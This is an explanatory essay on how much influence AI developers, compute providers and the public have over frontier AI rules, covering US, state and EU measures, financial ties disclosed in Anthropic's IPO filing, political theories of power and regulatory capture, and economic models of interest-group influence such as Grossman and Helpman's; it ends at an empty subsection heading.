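# How much influence AI developers, compute providers and the public have over frontier AI rules

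## Who makes frontier AI rules and who has a stake in them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The United States, several of its states and the European Union now have rules that affect these systems. Some require companies to publish how they test their models for danger, others restrict where companies may sell advanced chips, and others govern the data centres where the models run. Each rule shifts money and risk from some people to others, and AI developers, compute providers and the public have the most to gain or lose.

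AI developers, also called AI labs, are the companies that train frontier systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Compute providers supply the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run their models. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out computing power from their data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute providers" only for firms that rent out computing power, which excludes chip designers. The wider sense is more useful for studying political influence, because export limits first affect the companies that sell chips.

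The public is everyone affected by frontier AI who neither owns nor works for a developer or a compute provider. It makes sense not to count small holdings, such as Nvidia shares held through a pension fund, as ownership. A harder problem is that members of the public want different things. The public includes a programmer who works faster with Claude, an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image model and a family living beside a data centre. A rule that pleases one of them may well harm another.

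### What each group stands to gain or lose

Rules on safety testing and disclosure fall mainly on developers. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, is a typical example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required these large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

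Duties like these take up a developer's staff time, perhaps cause some delay, and can bring out facts that it would prefer to keep private. They can also benefit the developer. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a single company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A cautious developer therefore gains from a rule that binds all of them. Rules can also help established companies by hindering new competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that established companies may use lobbying to keep new firms out, and an expensive test is a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue (though thresholds like Utah's would spare small firms most of the burden). We therefore can't tell from a developer's support for a safety law whether the law is a burden to it.

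Compute providers mostly fall outside frontier AI laws. That could change under a proposal by Heim and colleagues, which would have providers keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. The public gains earlier warning of dangerous systems but may wait longer for useful ones because of compliance.

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. A developer might face claims far larger than any fine for a missing report, so it has an interest in clear limits on what it can owe. Injured people want compensation, and everyone else benefits if the prospect of paying makes developers more careful. A compute provider is less directly involved in the harm, but it would lose a customer if a judgment ruined a developer. Business opinion on liability varies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,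 Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called that month for AI liability rules alongside mandatory incident reporting.

Chip designers have the most to lose from limits on chip exports. Licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe show that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped as of May, and a full ban would end the prospect of those sales. American developers have reason to favor limits, because fewer chips in China mean weaker Chinese competitors and might mean more chips at home. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported, but whether an export ban would relieve that shortage depends on what the factories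 could make instead. The public's stake is largely national security, which is very hard to express in dollars.

The groups' interests divide differently over data-centre permits and power charges. Compute providers want sites and grid connections quickly, and developers want them nearly as much, because compute is their largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. People who live near a site may gain construction work and tax revenue, but they also put up with the noise. Where a utility spreads the cost of new power lines over all its customers, households far from the site help pay for them.

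Preemption is a national law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. It would spare a developer with customers in every state from following fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so it is better read as a statement of what the industry wants than as a measurement.

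The effect on the public depends on what replaces the state laws. A weak national rule that voids stronger state ones leaves people with less protection, while "floor preemption" lets stricter state laws survive. Both sides recognize that the label settles little. At a December 2026 panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, accepted that a federal law could bring consistency, provided that Congress matched the strongest state protections. Compute providers have less at stake here, unless the national law also affects state rules on power and land.

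### Who decides, and with what force

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes and the President signs or vetoes them. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as Utah's bill. It will come before a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers from January 2027. Federal agencies act within the powers Congress gives them. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Justice Department goes to court. State legislatures and governors make their own laws on safety and liability. State utility commissions approve most of the prices that households and data centres pay for power, and local authorities grant most building permits.

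In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and both the elected Parliament and the Council of member governments must agree to them. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. American developers have to follow those rules if they offer their models in the EU.

The legal form of a demand on a company determines whether anyone can enforce it. A statute binds private companies, and courts can impose its penalties until a later statute repeals it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule also binds companies, but the agency needs authority from a statute to issue it, and a later administration can begin withdrawing it. In November 2026, the Commerce Department used an interim rule, without waiting for Congress, to act against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

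Agencies also publish policy statements, which only set out how they read the law. In July 2026, the FTC proposed one under which a federal regulatory scheme would override state AI laws that conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy group, responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

An executive order is an instruction to the federal government that a President can issue alone and a successor can revoke alone. Heim and colleagues explain that under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the government had begun to require compute providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task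 force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld certain federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Lawsuits and the loss of funds can have much the same effect as preemption if states give in. But the order did not cancel any state's AI law, so a state that is willing to fight keeps its law until a court rules.

Voluntary commitments have the least force. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on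 Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the President but not the law. A contract is an option between a promise and a law, and Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend using one to give an outsider the power to stop a developer's work. They argue that at most labs today, an outsider can only ask, warn or publish.

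The table gives seven of the most important measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Jurisdiction | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Union | Applied from 2 August 2025 | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| SB 53 | California | In force from 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
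| RAISE Act | New York | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models |
| Interim rule on renting restricted chips | United States (Commerce Department) | 16 November 2026 | Compute providers that serve Chinese AI developers from overseas data centres |
| Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | United States (President) | 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies |
| Order on government review of models before release | United States (President) | June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers take part by choice |
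| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States (President and companies) | 29 September 2026 | Nobody in law; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made the promises |

A simple count of the rules would give the Accord the same weight as SB 53. All the statutes in the table bind developers, and an agency issued the only measure that binds compute providers as such.

### Why the groups are hard to separate

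Developers and compute providers share members and interests. Several companies belong to both groups, and many of the rest own, supply or owe money to one another. The public is more or less a separate group, with its own members and interests.

Google trains Gemini, designs the TPU chips it runs on and rents those chips to other developers. SpaceX trains models through its AI arm, which also sells computing power to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud businesses and have invested in developers. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies behind the leading labs, including Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. In November 2026, Microsoft also bought shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing. The other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and the chip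 manufacturers Micron and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Nvidia also has holdings in dozens of other AI companies. Some of the companies Nvidia invests in, including Anthropic, run their models on its chips.

The prospectus for Anthropic's listing gives the most detailed public account of financial ties between AI developers and compute providers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more, subject to conditions. Bloomberg calculated from the filing that Amazon's economic stake before the listing was roughly 9% and Google's at least 6.6%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert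 into about another 11%. Contracts limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit.

These holdings are large even for Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its Anthropic investment at about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing. That figure assumed Anthropic was worth $380 billion, but by the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, its market value was about $1.75 trillion. Part of Amazon's holding in April was nonvoting stock, so a financial interest in a developer does not necessarily give the investor a say in how the developer behaves, in politics or otherwise.

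Money also flows from Anthropic to its compute providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus commits it to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing power, whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments fall due only as the providers deliver. Anthropic has also committed to $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceX's AI arm. Broadcom is also a creditor. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and accumulate interest at 9%.

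The Korea Times puts the total at nearly $900 billion, while Tom's Hardware did its own addition and got roughly $800 billion. The $276.2 billion in minimum payments to the three cloud companies is the firmer number, because the larger totals include deals with a maximum but no stated minimum.

The cloud companies also sell Claude. Customers who bought it through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The same three companies sell AI models that compete with Claude. If a safety law slowed Anthropic's sales, Amazon would lose money as a shareholder, compute provider and reseller, but might regain a little as a competitor. Amazon would have to weigh all four interests, so an outsider could not predict its position on the law just from knowing that it provides compute. Anthropic's figures are unusually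 complete because it had to publish them, and other developers' ties to cloud companies may differ in size and kind.

This arrangement of interests and powers raises the questions of how much influence AI developers, compute providers and the public each have over frontier AI rules, and whether anyone can work this out from the rules governments adopt.

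## What counts as political influence

A group has influence over a rule if the rule would have been different without it. The best-known version of this idea comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". Nobody can observe the rule that would have existed without the group, so every claim about influence rests partly on an estimate.

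Dahl illustrated the definition with traffic. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, they will comply, but they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes cars turn off their usual route does change what the drivers do. Like the man on the corner, a developer that urges a legislature to pass a bill it was already about to pass doesn't change the outcome.

The amount of power, in Dahl's formula, is a difference between two probabilities:

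M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance of a response if the actor acts, and p₂ is the chance if the actor doesn't. In Dahl's example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting to raise taxes if the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. Suppose an AI safety bill has a 0.6 chance of passing if developers don't lobby against it and a 0.4 chance if they do. Lobbying lowers its chance by 0.2, and developers have had that much influence even if the bill passes. They can also change what a bill contains. If lobbying had extended the 15-day reporting deadline in Utah's HB 286 to 30 days, developers would have influenced the bill even if its chance of passing stayed the same.

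The definition doesn't specify what to remove when imagining the world without a group. If AI developers didn't exist, there would be no frontier AI rules, but that doesn't help measure their influence. It makes more sense to imagine the companies without something specific, such as their lobbying or their ability to build the next data centre in another state. The estimate of their influence may depend on which of these is removed.

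Influence over different decisions also has no common scale. Dahl could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it meaningless to ask whether he or the police had more power, unless one was willing to treat the two situations as comparable. Similarly, Nvidia's influence over chip exports and OpenAI's influence over a state safety law don't show which company has more influence overall.

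### Spending, access and luck

Dahl distinguished an actor's resources, such as a lobbying budget, from the responses the actor can obtain. He called the resources the base of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) show that resources can be a misleading sign of power. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but the gun made no difference, because he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle and would have stopped for an unarmed one. Similarly, a company's threat to fund a legislator's opponent makes no difference to the vote if the legislator already meant to vote the company's way.

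Access is the chance to make a case to decision-makers, for example at a private meeting or a hearing. It often helps, but an official can listen to a company and then ignore it. Officials may also prefer to meet people they already agree with, so frequent meetings may result from shared views rather than cause them.

Preference attainment is how close the adopted rule comes to what a group wanted, whatever the cause. When HB 286 died, any developer that disliked the bill got what it wanted, but the White House opposed the bill too. If White House pressure killed it and no developer had asked for that pressure, those developers got what they wanted by luck.

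The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck. *Power and luck*, an article on the sociologist Steven Lukes's website, quotes Barry's definition of power as a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction he wants. A lucky group gets the outcome it wants without having affected it.

Some theorists extend the idea of luck to groups that regularly get what they want without trying, because of how society is organized. *Power and luck* objects that calling this "luck" explains nothing and takes the politics out of it. The objection is strong when a government is responding to the group. If officials soften a rule because they fear a company will invest elsewhere, the company has changed the rule without doing anything, and the counterfactual definition rightly counts that as influence. The company was lucky if officials would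 have softened the rule anyway.

### Influence that leaves little trace

Some influence occurs before a bill exists. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz criticized Dahl's study of politics in New Haven, where a commission of prominent citizens rarely resisted the mayor. Dahl took the commission's failure to start or veto proposals as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". They later used the term "nondecision-making", also known as agenda control, for limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

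Suppose a state senator drafts a bill that would make developers liable for harm their models cause. She remembers how hard a large developer fought a similar bill in a neighboring state, and she decides not to introduce hers. There is no vote to study and perhaps no lobbying to disclose. The developer still had influence, because she would have introduced the bill if she hadn't expected a fight. But the public record would look the same if she had expected a veto from the governor, or had worried about losing federal broadband money under President Trump's order on state AI laws. To attribute her decision to the developer, a researcher would need evidence of her reasons, such as her notes or a staff member's account.

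Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the idea of nondecisions mixed up deliberate covert control with a general bias in the political system, and that it did not help empirical research. Bachrach and Baratz answered in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that in a stable society, the most powerful people are those who shape its norms and procedures. They may be right, but that makes influence harder to measure, because many people shape norms and norms change slowly.

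Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that a group can exercise power by shaping what other people want, so that they never object. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, mentions a possible AI case, a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign by Meta that presented data centres as a boon to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. If the advertisements persuaded residents who would otherwise have fought a permit, Meta influenced the decision without approaching any official. Showing this would take evidence that the advertisements changed residents' minds and that their opposition would have affected the decision. Some residents may welcome a data centre simply for the tax revenue, so their support alone doesn't show that they were fooled.

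Businesses can also influence governments through their decisions about whether to invest. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Voters blame governments for unemployment and slow growth, but companies make most of the decisions about where to build and whom to hire. Officials therefore have a reason to consider what companies need even when no one lobbies them. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. Testing whether this was the effect Lindblom described would mean asking whether officials would have kept the laws if the companies had nowhere else to go, since some officials might have wanted fewer rules regardless.

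### How researchers measure influence

Political scientists mainly use three methods to measure the influence of interest groups: process tracing, asking participants and measuring preference attainment. Andreas Dür compared these methods in a 2008 article on lobbying in the European Union.

In process tracing, a researcher uses drafts, meeting records, amendments and interviews to reconstruct how a rule came about. Under Dahl's conditions for a power relation, the attempt to influence must come before the response, and the two parties must have some connection. Suppose a company sends a legislator a memo asking for an exemption, and the same wording appears in the bill a week later. That is good evidence of influence, though the legislator's staff may have already planned the exemption, or both sides may have copied the wording from a third party. The method misses unrecorded private conversations,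 and it often misses bills that a senator drafts but never introduces. It is also slow, so researchers can cover only a few cases, and they tend to choose dramatic ones.

A quicker method is to ask officials, lobbyists or outside experts who influenced a decision, which can reveal private contacts that documents don't show. But the answers record people's impressions. A lobbyist may exaggerate her success to please clients, and an official may deny that anyone swayed him. Questions about general influence also fail to show whether the same people are powerful on every issue. Dahl criticized a study of a large Southern city for this reason. The researcher had asked local leaders to choose, from a list of forty, the ten people they would want to decide on a community project, and inferred that a small group at the top made the key decisions. But the question did not separate taxes from schools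 or new industry. A survey that asks how influential Google is over "AI policy" has the same flaw.

Researchers who measure preference attainment compare what each group wanted with what the government adopted. Suppose a developer wants 30 days to report an incident, a safety group wants 3, and the law allows 20. The developer missed its target by 10 days and the safety group by 17, so the developer did better. Researchers can repeat this calculation over hundreds of issues, including ones where all the lobbying was private. But if the legislature had settled on 20 days before it heard from either group, neither had any influence. Groups may also ask for more than they want to leave room to concede, which makes their attainment look lower than it is.

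Dahl ran into another problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign and tax policy from 1946 to 1954. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes instead. This created what Dahl called "the problem of the chameleon". A senator who waits to see which way the Senate is leaning and then votes that way is always on the winning side and scores as highly influential without changing anything. A developer that endorses safety bills only when they are certain to pass would look equally influential. Bachrach and Baratz make the same point about a President who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept.

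Estimates of political weights, which measure how much a government values one group's gains relative to another's, also start from the rules adopted, so luck can distort them too. The three methods go wrong in different ways, so a finding is more convincing if more than one supports it.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions cause rules or their enforcement to serve it at the expense of the public interest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) splits the definition into an outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produces it. Anyone who alleges capture has to show both, including that the influence caused the outcome. A weak safety law isn't capture if legislators would have written it without industry pressure, and neither is a law that industry shaped if the public is better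 off for it.

Birhane and colleagues quote a looser definition by Shapiro, under which capture occurs when agencies "consistently" adopt policies that regulated companies favor. This definition only tests whether companies get the policies they want, so an industry could meet it by luck, without having influenced the agency.

The public interest is also difficult to define. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. People who disagree about how much weight innovation deserves will disagree about whether a light rule reflects regulatory capture.

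The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture described established companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Later writers extended the idea to include rules that are too weak and laws that agencies fail to enforce. Capture could therefore make AI rules either stricter or looser than the public interest requires, so we can't tell from a law's strictness alone whether industry captured it.

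#### Interviews with 17 experts

Wei and colleagues' interviews, an early study of how AI companies try to influence US policy, took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, with a few from Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing.

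Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The researchers use the term for steering policy discussion toward some problems and away from others, which is broader than keeping a bill from being introduced. Advocacy, such as lobbying legislators directly, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered industry influence over academics who then advise policymakers, and nine covered companies' control over what information they share with government. Seven covered influence through the media, and seven covered influence through the high status of technology leaders.

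Interviewees mostly worried that industry would push for weak rules or none, and some pointed to industry attempts to narrow the EU's definition of advanced models. But most did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

The study is valuable as a list of channels to investigate, especially since many of these contacts are private. Its counts record only how often a topic came up, so 15 mentions of agenda-setting and 13 of advocacy do not mean that agenda-setting had more effect. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. The interviews predate most of the rules now in force, including California's SB 53.

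#### The count of 249 instances

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people coded each article separately, then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Eleven of the 100 articles contained none.

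Coding the articles took a lot of judgment. In the initial coding, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different pair of coders might still have reached a different total.

The choice of articles mattered at least as much. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, because the forum collection was built around stories of capture, while Reuters, as a wire service, reports the events of the day. Reuters articles from early 2025 averaged about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods. That rise could come from more capture or just from different news.

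Even a perfect count would not measure influence. A failed lobbying campaign counts the same as one that led to a law being rewritten, and pressure that never reaches a newspaper is not counted. Many instances have no direct connection to making rules. Disregard for existing laws, for example, made up 17% of the total, and a company can break a privacy law without affecting how anyone writes the next one. The category "government adopting industry framing" also does not separate officials whom industry persuaded from those who already agreed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure the extent of capture or its causal effect on regulation, although they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The count does show that the press often reports conduct that Birhane and colleagues consider a route to capture.

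#### When industry and campaigners agree

Industry influence can improve a rule. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policymaking both inevitable and desirable, because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack. A developer might point out that a proposed test can't detect the danger it is meant to find, and suggest one that can. If the regulator adopts the better test, the developer has influenced the rule in a way that benefits the public. But the regulator needs some expertise of its own to tell this advice from a request for an easier test, so Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government and civil society.

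Others conclude that governments should write fewer AI laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather rely on general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, arguing that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private alternatives to regulation, draws a similar conclusion from the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from because their legal competitors had to close that day.

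In R Street's version, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. The campaigners sincerely want strict rules, which gives the companies a respectable reason to support rules that burden smaller rivals. R Street thinks developers have a strong motive to support such rules, because leadership in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. But a motive is not evidence that the companies influenced a particular law. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that industry would make the rules too weak.

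The theory also makes influence harder to measure. R Street says the outcome is the same as if industry had lobbied for the law directly, but the credit for it may differ. If campaigners could have passed a safety law alone, the developers that benefit were just lucky. If the law needed both groups, each had influence. If either group could have passed it alone, neither had influence under the counterfactual test, because removing one group leaves the law in place, even though the law would fail if both were removed. A researcher would have to work out which votes each group could have won by itself, which a joint letter of support doesn't show.

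## How economic models weigh interest groups

Economists can use models of policymaking to estimate what rule a government would have adopted without a particular group. They write down what each group gains or loses from a rule and how much the government values those gains, then remove a group and calculate the rule again. Economists have worked on such models since the 1960s, mostly to explain tariffs and price controls. Each of the main models adds something the earlier ones left out.

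### Why small groups organize more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups act on a shared interest and others don't. If a group wins a better rule, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore has a reason to free ride, leaving the work and expense to others.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and benefit 250 million people by $4 each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the developers would lose. But if a $20 million lobbying campaign has an even chance of stopping the rule, any one developer would come out ahead by paying for all of it. A member of the public has no such reason to spend even $4 campaigning for the rule, because a contribution that small would almost certainly make no difference. The developers may try to free ride on each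 other, but five companies can agree on how to split the bill and will notice if one doesn't pay.

Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small stakes. Large groups can still organize if they offer members something that nonmembers can't get, as a trade union might with insurance. Bombardini found that industries whose firms vary more in size tend to get more trade protection. This fits Olson's logic, because a very large firm, such as Nvidia, can profit from lobbying without a trade association, even if its smaller rivals pay nothing.

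Lee makes the stronger claim in *Politics and Foreign Trade* that the fewer people a policy benefits, the more power they often have in supporting it. But being small only helps a group organize. A small group also has fewer votes, and Olson's theory doesn't explain how an official would weigh the group's wishes against everyone else's.

### Buying regulation, and the limits on what money buys

Stigler's 1971 account of capture describes regulation as something an industry acquires from politicians. The industry wants subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. Politicians want votes and money, which an organized industry can supply. One of Stigler's tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, and states with short rail hauls tended to set lower limits.

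Industries don't get everything they ask for, as they would if regulation simply went to the best-organized buyer. Sam Peltzman explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a regulator sets a price and wants political support from both the industry and its customers. Customers' support falls as the price rises, while the industry's support rises with its profits.

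At the price that maximizes profit, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing, because profit barely changes near its peak. Customers still notice the saving, so the regulator gains support by making the cut. At the competitive price, where the industry earns no extra profit, a small increase wins enough support from the industry to make up for the customers' annoyance. The regulator therefore settles on a price in between, where raising it by another dollar would lose as much support from customers as it gained from the industry. Similarly, a developer might care very little whether it has 30 days or 29 to report an incident, so a legislator can shorten the deadline by a day for a safety group and lose almost no political support. If Peltzman is right, we should expect a moderate rule even when the industry is powerful.

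Gary Becker added competition between groups in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model, each group decides how much to spend on political pressure, given what its opponents spend, and the result depends on their relative pressure. Olson's problem of organizing becomes one of cost, because a group that controls free riding well gets more pressure from each dollar. A group that organizes badly can still succeed if its opponents organize worse.

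Becker also showed how waste limits what a group can win. Suppose weakening a safety rule slightly saves developers $1 million and costs the public $1.1 million. Weakening it further saves developers another $1 million but costs the public another $2 million, because the rule no longer covers serious dangers. Developers have as much reason to push for the second change as for the first, but the public has nearly twice as much reason to resist it. Becker therefore expected more harmful policies to meet more resistance, and he expected groups to seek favors in the least wasteful form available.

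This theory is much more hopeful than Stigler's, but it depends on the losers knowing what they lose. A safety test's value won't make people fight harder for it if they have never heard of it. A wasteful policy may also survive because the public organizes badly.

### Swing voters

In models of probabilistic voting, which Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull developed in a 1987 article on redistribution, groups gain influence through their votes instead of their spending. Two candidates each propose a policy. Voters care about the policy but also about other things, such as party loyalty, and the candidates can only estimate how likely each person is to switch sides. The candidates focus most on the groups in which a given benefit would change the most votes.

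Suppose a state has one million voters who live near data centres and one million who live elsewhere. A policy worth $100 to each person would win over 3% of the first group but only 1% of the second, because most voters in the second group are loyal to a party. A candidate would therefore gain 30,000 votes by offering the benefit to people near data centres and 10,000 by offering it to the others. Each dollar of benefit wins three times as many votes in the first group, so that group has three times the political weight despite being the same size. The other candidate has the same incentive and makes the same offer.

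The model is useful for thinking about the public, whose members may have very different weights. It is less useful for developers and compute providers, because companies can't vote and would count only through the votes of people such as their employees and shareholders. To explain companies' influence fully, a model also has to include money.

### Grossman and Helpman's model

To explain tariffs, the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman combined political contributions and public welfare in a single formula in *Protection For Sale* (1992, final version 1994). The method works for any rule that a government can tighten or loosen by degrees.

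The model takes it as given that some groups have organized and others haven't. Let s be the stringency of an AI rule, and let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be what developers, compute providers and the public gain from it in dollars, with losses as negative numbers. Suppose the two industries have organized and the public hasn't. Each industry tells the government how much it would contribute at every possible value of s. These contributions are C₁ for developers and C₂ for compute providers. The government then chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

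G = C₁ + C₂ + a(W₁ + W₂ + W₃)

The number a is how much the government values a dollar of total welfare, including the welfare of the organized groups, compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is 4, the government will give up $1 of total welfare only for at least $4 in contributions.

An interest group does best when its offers to the government rise and fall with what the policy is worth to it, at least for small changes around the rule the government chooses. Economists call these offers truthful. Suppose loosening the rule slightly would be worth $10 million to developers, and the government would need an extra $8 million to agree. If developers offered only $6 million, the government would refuse. If they offered $9 million, it would agree and they would come out $1 million ahead. If they offered $12 million, it would also agree, but they would lose $2 million.

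To express this in symbols, let a prime mark (′) stand for the change caused by a tiny increase in s. At the government's best choice, a tiny change in s no longer increases G, so

C₁′ + C₂′ + a(W₁′ + W₂′ + W₃′) = 0

Developers and the government must also have no better deal available to the two of them together. Developers keep W₁ − C₁ after paying, so adding their net gain to the government's total gives a second condition:

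(W₁′ − C₁′) + C₁′ + C₂′ + a(W₁′ + W₂′ + W₃′) = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves W₁′ − C₁′ = 0, or C₁′ = W₁′. This is the truthful offer again. The same argument gives C₂′ = W₂′ for compute providers. Putting both into the first equation and collecting terms gives

(1 + a)W₁′ + (1 + a)W₂′ + aW₃′ = 0

The government behaves as if a dollar to either industry had weight 1 + a and a dollar to the public had weight a. Everyone's welfare gets weight a because the government cares about it directly, and the industries get an additional 1 because their contributions rise and fall with their own welfare. The weight of an organized group relative to the public is therefore (1 + a)/a, which is 1.25 when a is 4. The government would then adopt a slightly stricter rule that costs developers $1 only if it benefited the public by more than $1.25.

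#### Why groups would make truthful offers

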